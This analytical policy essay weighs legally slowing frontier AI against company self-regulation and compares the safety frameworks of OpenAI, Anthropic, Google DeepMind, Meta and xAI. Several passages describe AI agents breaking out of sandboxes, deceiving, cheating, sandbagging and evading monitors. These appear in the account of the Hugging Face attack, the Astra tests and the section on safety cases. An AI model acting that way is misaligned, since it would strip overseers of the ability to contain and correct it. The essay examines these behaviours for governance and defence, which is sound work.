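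Huang's argument has a different problem, which is that governments set binding safety standards for other engineering problems, such as bridges and aircraft. Engineers do the work, but regulators can stop them from opening an unsafe bridge. Building a system also doesn't guarantee control over it, as OpenAI found in July.

Congress could deal with outdated thresholds by setting a general duty in law and letting an agency update the numbers, but the agency's staff would still need time to understand each new kind of model. The argument that officials know too little is therefore strongest against detailed rules on how to train a model and weakest against a duty to report what a model can do. A mandated slowdown falls in between, because officials would not have to know how to make a model safe, but they would have to decide which models to slow and when to let them continue.

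### Delay has a cost

Trump expects AI to be "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to The Korea Times, and in September he warned against killing "the Golden Goose". If he is right about how big AI will be, a delay does a lot of harm. New medicines arrive later, so some people die who would have lived, and incomes rise later too.

Opponents of licensing expect regulators to be too slow because these losses are hard to see. An official who approves a harmful product will face public anger, but nobody can name the patients whom an earlier approval would have saved. In June, Sacks warned against "an FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. The idea had support inside the White House. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, had said officials were studying an order under which companies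 would release models once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

Delay can also hurt defenders, because a model that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair it as well as attackers. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies so they could strengthen their defences. They would not have had it if a law had stopped Anthropic from training it. However, Anthropic also withheld the model from the public, which gave the defenders a head start. Delaying public release can therefore help defenders if they get early access, unlike delaying training, which sets them back along with everyone else.

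A rough calculation can compare the cost of a six-month delay with the benefit of a small cut in the chance of catastrophe. Its inputs are assumptions in round numbers, not forecasts:

- AI will eventually prevent 5% of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, which saves 3 million lives a year.
- AI will eventually add 10% to world output of about $120 trillion, or $12 trillion a year. If $2 million of output is worth as much as one life, this equals another 6 million lives a year.
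- The delay postpones all of these benefits by six months.
- The catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. Future generations do not count.

The full benefit is 9 million lives saved a year, so a half-year delay means 4.5 million fewer lives saved. This holds even if the benefits arrive gradually, because the delay moves the whole curve of rising benefits half a year later. The total loss is half a year multiplied by the level at which the curve settles.

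The expected number of lives saved by the delay is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the number of people the catastrophe would kill. The delay breaks even when this equals 4.5 million. On these assumptions, a six-month delay saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the chance of human extinction, which would kill 8 billion people, by more than about 0.056 percentage points, or 1 in 1,800. The table also shows the result for a catastrophe that kills 100 million people.

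| What the delay does to the chance of catastrophe | Net result if the catastrophe would kill 8 billion | Net result if it would kill 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 1 percentage point | 75.5 million lives gained | 3.5 million lost |
| Cuts it by 0.1 points | 3.5 million gained | 4.4 million lost |
| Cuts it by 0.01 points | 3.7 million lost | 4.5 million lost |
| Leaves it unchanged | 4.5 million lost | 4.5 million lost |
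| Raises it by 0.1 points | 12.5 million lost | 4.6 million lost |

If the danger is extinction, the result depends mainly on how much the delay changes the risk. Greater optimism about the benefits matters less, because even if AI eventually prevented every death in the world, the break-even point would rise only to about 0.4%. Nobody has measured how six months would change the chance of catastrophe, and people disagree about whether it would go up or down. Researchers might use the time to find and repair a serious flaw, but they might also find nothing, or a less careful developer might take the lead.

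The reduction in risk needed to justify the delay also depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. If it would kill 100 million, the delay has to cut its probability by 4.5 percentage points to break even. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a delay for a much smaller cut in the risk of extinction.

The assumption about timing probably overstates the harm from delay. Existing models would stay in use during a slowdown, and hospitals and businesses would still be learning how to use them. If the benefits slipped by three months instead of six, the harm and the break-even point would both halve. The argument from delay is therefore strong against a stoppage that gives researchers no specific task, but much weaker against a delay that lasts until they have fixed a known problem.

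### Rules can protect the companies that help write them

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal outcome, because companies care intensely about the rules for their own industry while most voters pay little attention. Sacks accused Amodei of regulatory capture in September, and Garekar explains the alleged capture as an attempt to hobble newer rivals. Sacks also accused the laboratories of wanting to suspend antitrust law to "form a cartel" and wanting evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier". He disputes that METR is independent, claiming that it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff.

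A rule can favor large companies over small ones even if nobody intends it to, because much of the cost of complying is the same for both. Suppose that audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20%. The start-up might also have to pass tests that its larger rivals had designed around their own methods. Zuckerberg thinks a balance of power within the industry is essential to safety, so on his view a rule that drove out smaller developers could make AI more dangerous.

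Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A rule that bankrupted Anthropic would not protect it from newer rivals, so Trump and Sacks cannot both be right about the same rule. Fitzpatrick offers a third explanation, that the companies want rules that bind their competitors too. The companies' request for regulation fits all three accounts, so it is weak evidence of their motives.

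The contents of a proposal are better evidence. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would burden Anthropic and OpenAI but not most start-ups, although it could still hold back a rival that was about to catch up. If a proposal required every developer to buy the same audit, Sacks's suspicion would be more plausible. Sacks also has interests in the outcome. CBS News noted that he has invested in SpaceX and Facebook, whose controlling shareholders, Musk and Zuckerberg, compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

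Anyone who fears the companies' influence over a regulator should also worry about the standards that the Accord's signatories may write without a regulator. But voluntary standards have one advantage, which is that a newcomer can ignore them without breaking the law.

### A rival state would not stop

Many opponents of a slowdown consider competition with China the decisive objection. They argue that the American lead is short, that Chinese developers would keep going, and that whoever gets ahead will gain a large and lasting advantage. In June, Sacks put the lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". In September, he told CBS News that the Chinese would "race ahead" if Americans paused all development. Trump said there would be no "second place".

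On Sacks's estimate, a six-month stop in the United States would erase between two-thirds and all of the US lead over China if China kept its present speed. Trump describes the lead as much larger, in which case the same delay would erase a smaller share of it.

Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies urging them to slow down along with the American companies, and none had replied by 20 September, according to CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 20, 2026* (2026). Their silence fits Sacks's prediction, but it is weak evidence about what the Chinese government would accept in a negotiation, since a company has little reason to promise a foreign legislator that it will slow down.

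Khanna also argues that winning would be worth little. "Winning an AI war is like winning a nuclear war," he said, because losing control would be a catastrophe for everyone. Being first is an advantage only if the winner can control what it has built. Fitzpatrick accepts that American companies would lose out if they alone adopted guardrails, and concludes that the United States should press for international ones. Even Kratsios called dialogue with China essential for avoiding shared risks. The rival-state argument is therefore much stronger against a long American pause than against a short delay or a limit that both countries adopt.

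It is also hard to reconcile with the argument that companies can simply stop. If every month counts, a voluntary six-month delay by the leading American companies loses the country as much ground as a compulsory one. Yet Sacks says he would support a company's decision to slow down. He could reconcile the two positions by expecting few companies to slow down, or by trusting them to do so only when the danger justifies the lost time. The second answer makes the companies' judgement the main safeguard, even though a company that slows down bears the losses itself and shares the benefit with everyone else.

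## How the companies' own safety frameworks work

The administration relies on companies to judge when their own models are too dangerous, and the companies' safety frameworks set out how they do this. Each framework starts with a list of dangers and ends with a decision about training or release. The names and levels differ between companies, but the steps are similar. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, all three set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate.

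### From a list of dangers to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually clear about who decides. The company tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The model must have a plausible route to causing the harm, and staff must be able to measure the ability that would cause it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be new, meaning that older tools could not produce it, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

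Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, approves the threat models, which describe how a particular harm could occur. Because a danger must be measurable to qualify, one that nobody can test for yet gets no threshold, however serious it might be. OpenAI keeps a separate research list for dangers that don't yet qualify, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist being shut down.

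The next step is to set capability thresholds. OpenAI has two for each danger, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process using laboratory equipment without human involvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

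Staff then test the model. They use a version that almost never refuses a request, since an attacker might find a way around the refusals, and they give it the best available tools. They run automated tests first because these are easy to rerun for every new model. If the results are unclear, human experts can run slower studies, including laboratory experiments. OpenAI treats any result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because someone may later find a way to elicit stronger performance from the same model. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

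The Safety Advisory Group compares the results with the thresholds. It can conclude that the model has crossed one, that it has not, or that staff need to do more research. The group bases this conclusion on both the scores and how reliable the tests were.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff choose safeguards and write a report on how well these work and how much risk remains. They can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, or giving access only to people they trust. They can also restrict what the model can reach and have a second AI system monitor its actions, in case it misbehaves by itself.

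The group then recommends whether to go ahead, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision, and he can make it without the group. Only the board of directors can overrule him, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms.

Anthropic divides the power slightly differently. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Dario Amodei decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members help choose the board and have no financial stake in the company. The decision needs approval from both the board and the trust only if Anthropic justifies it largely by arguing that rivals' models already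 pose similar risks.

The last step is publication. OpenAI publishes test results and its reasoning with major releases. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and may remove sensitive passages. In some cases, it must also send a fuller version to an outside reviewer within a week of the board receiving it. The reviewer has 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic can act before the review appears, although it hopes to move the review earlier.

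### Two thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they define it differently. OpenAI's Critical level is met if an AI agent outperforms human research scientists, or if models improve by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress.

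In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate fits two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Anthropic's threshold requires a smaller speedup than OpenAI's, double the normal rate of progress rather than five times, though the two companies use different baselines. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That looks close to Anthropic's threshold but does not establish that the company has crossed it, because the threshold covers AI capabilities as a whole and its baseline is the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research. The threshold also requires that further acceleration seem likely.

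Anthropic calls a model that crosses this threshold "highly capable", and its strongest promises about outside review and delay apply only to such models. Anthropic itself decides whether a model qualifies.

### Five policies compared

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated February 2026, replaced an earlier version that included a pledge to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, Anthropic recommends that developers secure any model able to help design new biological weapons well enough that even a well-funded group would be unlikely to steal it. Anthropic itself promises only to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones and to apply them to more kinds of misuse. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by thezvi, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle.

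Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

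These promises do not cover the case where a careless rival is close behind or ahead. Anthropic has written that it would strongly consider stopping in that situation, but it has not promised to. The two conditions also require good evidence about other companies' activities, which those companies mostly keep secret. A duty to delay is therefore least likely to apply in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

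OpenAI's rival clause, by contrast, allows the company to relax safeguards it would otherwise require if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than Fortune (2025) suggested when it summarized the clause as a willingness to consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. However, OpenAI judges the risk itself, and it only has to be more protective than the least careful company.

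After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI added working rules that the 2025 framework did not contain. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described stronger isolation of training systems from the internet and wider monitoring of models that use tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also promised to revise the framework. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release.

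Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls the thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* "critical capability levels." It also sets alert thresholds to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, internal councils review and approve a response plan. Google says that whether it adopts some of the measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

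Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* contains the plainest stopping rule of the five. Meta stops development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and the company cannot reduce the risk. A model does not "uniquely" enable an attack if it adds nothing to what people can already get elsewhere, so a rival's reckless release could bring Meta's own model below the threshold without Meta having to invoke a special clause.

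xAI's *Risk Management Framework* relies more on test scores. For example, xAI aims for a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information, and to lie in fewer than half the cases on a standard honesty test. Fixed numbers are easier to check than a description of an ability. But a refusal rate measures how well the safeguards work on a particular set of questions, not how dangerous the model would be if someone got past them.

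The table covers the editions named in the first column. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have revised theirs since 2025.

| Company and edition | Risks covered | Thresholds | What triggers a stop | Outside review | What happens if rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Descriptions of what a model can do | No capability level by itself. Anthropic promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. | Required for a highly capable model if the public report omits important information. The trust can also request it. | Anthropic makes no promise to delay. |
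| OpenAI, April 2025, with later working rules | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | High and Critical | High blocks release until safeguards are adequate. Critical halts development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. | OpenAI may use outside testers if it thinks a model warrants them. | OpenAI may relax safeguards but must stay more protective than the rival. |
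| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated research, misalignment | Critical capability levels, with earlier alerts | Release waits until an internal body accepts the safety case. | Google may consult outside experts. | Google may not adopt some measures. |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Moderate, high and critical risk | High risk blocks release. Critical risk stops development. | Outside experts help to identify threats. | A danger that is already available elsewhere may not count. |
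| xAI, August 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Mostly scores on tests | A failed test can block release. xAI may shut a system down in an emergency. | xAI may give outsiders a fuller version of its policy. | There is apparently no explicit clause. |

The frameworks differ widely in the risks they cover. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, even though US officials banned two of its models in June because of cybersecurity fears. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying the risk did not meet its criteria. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, includes "harmful manipulation" among its risk tiers. A law can require a company to address a risk that its voluntary policy leaves out.

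### How OpenAI classed Astra

The most important test of a framework so far concerns GPT-6 Astra. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability in Astra, which was still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

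A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended real systems, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

"Cannot rule out" is a weaker finding than "meets the threshold", but OpenAI acted on it at once. It began tightening security around Astra, paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

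Meanwhile, staff gathered more evidence, which OpenAI set out on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws described in its training data, which could have inflated the score, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and also found and used two zero-days that were not part of it.

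Human experts also led trials against a well-defended browser and operating system. When the browser opened a web page Astra had prepared, the attack broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. The published evidence supports the first condition fairly well, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so someone had to judge that Astra could probably do the same elsewhere. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, even though it meant more work and a more restricted product.

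The classification also exposed a gap in the framework. In April 2025 OpenAI had not written a safeguards standard for Critical models. It had committed to halting further development of any such model until it had one, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Astra appears to have reached it before the update was finished. On 18 August OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), while some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls.

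On 1 September OpenAI announced Astra's Critical classification and, in the same post, judged that the model's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Within 25 days of its first warning, the company had decided what protection a Critical model needs and concluded that Astra had it.

Some of the safeguards had measurable effects. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. Because Astra did not refuse about 1 attempt in 12, OpenAI added classifiers, which are programs that look for signs of misuse. OpenAI also ran a test based on the Hugging Face attack. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and the opportunity to try to break into surrounding systems instead of solving them. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to break in in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence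 about the behaviour that caused the July incident, but OpenAI designed the test after that incident, and a different situation might produce different misbehaviour.

The release began on 3 September with different levels of access. Most users would get Astra with strict limits on cybersecurity work. A small group of testers would get its advanced abilities first, followed by participants in Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme for people who defend computer systems. Accounts that OpenAI considered risky would face more refusals.

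These limits also affect legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt harmless tasks, including work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the developer interface stops entirely. The classification limited who could use Astra and how, but did not keep it off the market.

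### Safety cases for training runs

Astra reached a dangerous level before OpenAI had finished deciding how to handle it. Safety cases are one way to settle such questions earlier. Under a threshold system, stronger safeguards apply only once someone finds that a model is dangerous, whereas a safety case requires the developer to explain before it acts why it believes the action is safe enough.

Safety cases come from industries where accidents kill people, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). They describe a safety case as a way to justify deploying a system, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, which includes training. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases for training runs, and by November it listed them among its new processes.

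A safety case for a training run might start with the claim that the run will not cause serious harm outside the company. Three further claims could support it, each with evidence that OpenAI has described collecting:

- The model cannot reach the internet. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox.
- If the model does get out, staff will notice and stop it in time. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which can alert staff.
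- The model is unlikely to try. Tests during training look for deception, cheating and attempts to get around restrictions.

Writing a safety case down makes the weak points in its argument easier to find. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system first detected the activity. The safety case would have to explain why an hour is too short for the agent to do serious harm, or why the sandbox would contain it for that long.

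It would also have to show that the layers do not fail together. Suppose the sandbox and the monitoring each fail once in 100 dangerous attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 attempt in 10,000. But a model capable enough to escape the sandbox may also be capable enough to evade the monitoring. In the worst case, every attempt that defeats one defeats the other, and both fail in 1 attempt in 100, a hundred times as often as if the failures were independent.

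OpenAI addresses part of this problem by testing how easy its models are to monitor. A model that writes down its plan to cheat, for example, is easier to catch than one that leaves the plan out of its reasoning.

The value of a safety case depends on who checks it. OpenAI has written that the Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions at each stage and that the board's safety committee may oversee them. Both groups are part of OpenAI, which wants to train the model. A regulator or an independent expert could reject the same safety case, but OpenAI does not need their approval to begin training.

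### The race to the top

Defenders of safety frameworks argue that companies know more than legislators, can revise their rules faster and can get rivals to copy them. The Astra case supports the claims about knowledge and speed. OpenAI's staff could try the model on hard targets before release, and they began tightening controls within a day of deciding they could not rule out Critical capability. Their framework dated from April 2025, and a law passed then would have been much harder to correct.

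Supporters call the imitation of good practices a "race to the top". If one developer adopts a good safety practice, employees, customers and politicians press its rivals to match it. The first developer also does the hard work of making the practice function, so the others can copy it with less effort. A careful company can then improve the whole industry without any power over its competitors, as long as it stays important enough for them to notice.

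There is good evidence that companies copy each other's procedures. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI credits Meta's policy with partly informing the criteria for which dangers to track. The framework's reports on capabilities and safeguards also parallel those in Anthropic's policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, governments have also used company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

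It is less clear that companies copy burdensome measures. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar or lower cost, but does not promise to delay a model to do so. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses and the others do not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". If that is right, the race to the top can spread reports, tests and safeguards that are easy to adopt, but it cannot be relied on to spread long delays.

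Companies can also copy each other's exceptions, so imitation does not always improve their frameworks. OpenAI added its clause about less careful rivals in April 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic made its promises to delay depend on competitors. Both companies faced the same competition, so the timing does not prove that one influenced the other.

### Companies set, measure and move their own thresholds

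Under its own safety framework, an AI company sets the risk limits, tests its models against them and decides whether to act when a model exceeds them. This creates a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is honest, because finding that a model is dangerous can cost the company months of revenue.

The conflict matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, which is increasingly the case. Anthropic (2026) decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, which was a sensible way to handle the doubt, but its framework left that choice to the company.

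Unintentional measurement errors can also make release more likely. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. This makes a model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is. Anthropic thought the effect was probably small.

The people who run these tests also depend on the company for their jobs. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Either way, nothing in the framework would prevent the company from reorganizing or shrinking the team.

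Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, and three of those revisions changed the definition of a threshold. The July revision concerned automated AI research. Anthropic clarified that it would not count as a dramatic acceleration if AI tools doubled the speed of progress that would otherwise have halved, leaving the overall speed unchanged. Models able to replace its whole research staff would still cross the threshold. The reasoning is plausible, since this part of the threshold is meant to detect a speed-up. Still, the clarification makes that part harder to meet, and it came when AI was doing a growing share of the company's research.

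The timing of an earlier change looks more convenient. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered theft of its models by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic argued that the standard addressed threats in which insider theft played little part. That may be correct, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company changed the standard because it was wrong or because it was hard to meet.

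Some revisions tighten the rules. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. OpenAI's 2025 rewrite paid more attention to models that misbehave inside the company. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is critical of the rewrite but describes this part as much better than before. However, a company can easily keep a promise to reduce risk "sufficiently" if it also decides what is sufficient. The post argues that OpenAI had not specified how confident it must be in its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

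Publishing the rules reduces the problem somewhat. Anthropic lists each change in a public log, so critics can see when a threshold changed and ask why. California's law adds some legal force by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. But it lets companies set their own thresholds, so a developer can avoid breaking a strict rule by replacing it with a weaker one, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

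## The case for slowing development by law

People who want stricter laws than California's agree that companies should not set their own limits, but disagree about what the limits should be. Some would let development continue at a controlled speed. Others would stop work on the most capable systems for decades or permanently.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of several frontier companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, and Willison (2026) noted that the signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, a rival laboratory.

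The headline of CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates the employees' letter. In the passage CNN quoted, the signatories ask Washington to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. Someone could sign that and still believe no slowdown is needed yet. OpenAI's endorsement was just as conditional. The company wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted by Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

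Supporters of a legal slowdown argue that governments should start building the tools for it early because they take time to develop. Rivals will agree to slow down only if they can check on each other, and checking whether another company or country is secretly training a large model requires equipment, inspectors and agreed procedures. If governments wait until the danger is obvious, they may have to choose between doing nothing and imposing crude restrictions.

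Altman gave a different reason on a podcast after the attack. He said developers might have to slow down so that society has time to "harden around some of these new capability levels", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. Hospitals and banks, for example, need to repair their software before the next model can attack it.

### What Amodei wants the extra time for

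In June, Amodei worried in *Policy on the AI Exponential* about slow institutions, comparing governments to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A society whose government is that slow can speed up its lawmaking or slow down the technology. By September, Amodei was also calling for slower AI.

Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that he had seen in the Hugging Face attack what misaligned agents do in a group. Those agents did little economic damage, but Amodei argues that their abilities limited them, not their intentions. If the next swarm is much more capable and no better aligned, he expects damage that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

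Amodei's case depends on how researchers would use the time. Current models, unlike those of 2023, show how AI agents deceive, cheat and break into systems, so researchers can now study these failures directly. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also has in mind running the companies' operations more carefully, testing models for longer, and interpretability, the science of working out what happens inside a model.

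The September essay proposed three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei did not insist on that order. Because laws take time to pass, he also wanted companies to start setting standards together voluntarily.

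He still rejects a pause, for three reasons that Amodei set out in November. Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop.

The blogger Zvi, who wants stronger measures, points out that the first reason is an argument only against a pause that excludes China. He wants Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. He also says the essay does not explain why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why it would notice if it could not. This is the weakest part of Amodei's position, because a promise to stop when development becomes too dangerous is self-regulation, and Anthropic would be judging its own work.

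In a line Zvi quotes, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He thinks that companies copy each other's good practices, but that commercial competition also pushes them towards bad ones. A law would cover companies that don't copy the good practices. He therefore thinks a pause goes too far and self-regulation is not enough, and wants rules that let development continue but require every company to meet the same conditions.

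### The five principles

The November essay turned the three steps into an outline for legislation with five principles:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, including before training and internal use.
2. Outsiders would test and audit the models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, these could be public agencies or licensed private testers, and they could block training or deployment.
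3. Embedded evaluators would check inside each company that staff follow the practices the company describes.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human involvement.
5. The law would also pace the frontier more generally, so that companies had to show improvements in safety before crossing certain levels of capability.

The second principle of Amodei's plan departs furthest from the Accord because it would let an outsider refuse approval, whereas the Accord's auditors can only report to a company's own board.

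Zvi supports the first three principles but doubts that Congress could write them strictly enough. He doesn't know how a law could require a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for its real decisions. A test requirement has the same problem if a company can pass by running an easy test. This is an argument for letting testers choose the tests as well as block a model.

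Others think such powers are the danger. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Officials could block a model to punish a company they dislike. The objection applies most strongly to the second and fifth principles, which rely on judgement. A fixed waiting period gives officials much less discretion, because anyone can check whether it has passed.

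### How a waiting period works

In recursive self-improvement, each better model speeds up work on the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of losing control of AI systems, because securing, monitoring and shaping them would matter much more. A hidden flaw in one model could affect the design of the next before anyone found it.

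A waiting period interrupts this loop. For a set time after a frontier model finishes training, the company may not use it to make future models more capable. Staff can study the model and look for flaws during that time. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend it.

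The rule would be a small burden while humans do most of the research, but it would matter a great deal if AI took over that work. In an extreme case, a new model could do all the research for its successor in one day, training the successor would take 30 days, and each model would be 1.5 times as productive a researcher as the last. The table shows how far this loop could run in a year.

| Waiting period | Shortest time from one model to its successor | Successors in a year | Total gain in research productivity |
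|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 days | About 12 | About 130 times |
| 14 days | 45 days | About 8 | About 26 times |
| 60 days | 91 days | About 4 | About 5 times |
| 90 days | 121 days | About 3 | About 3.4 times |

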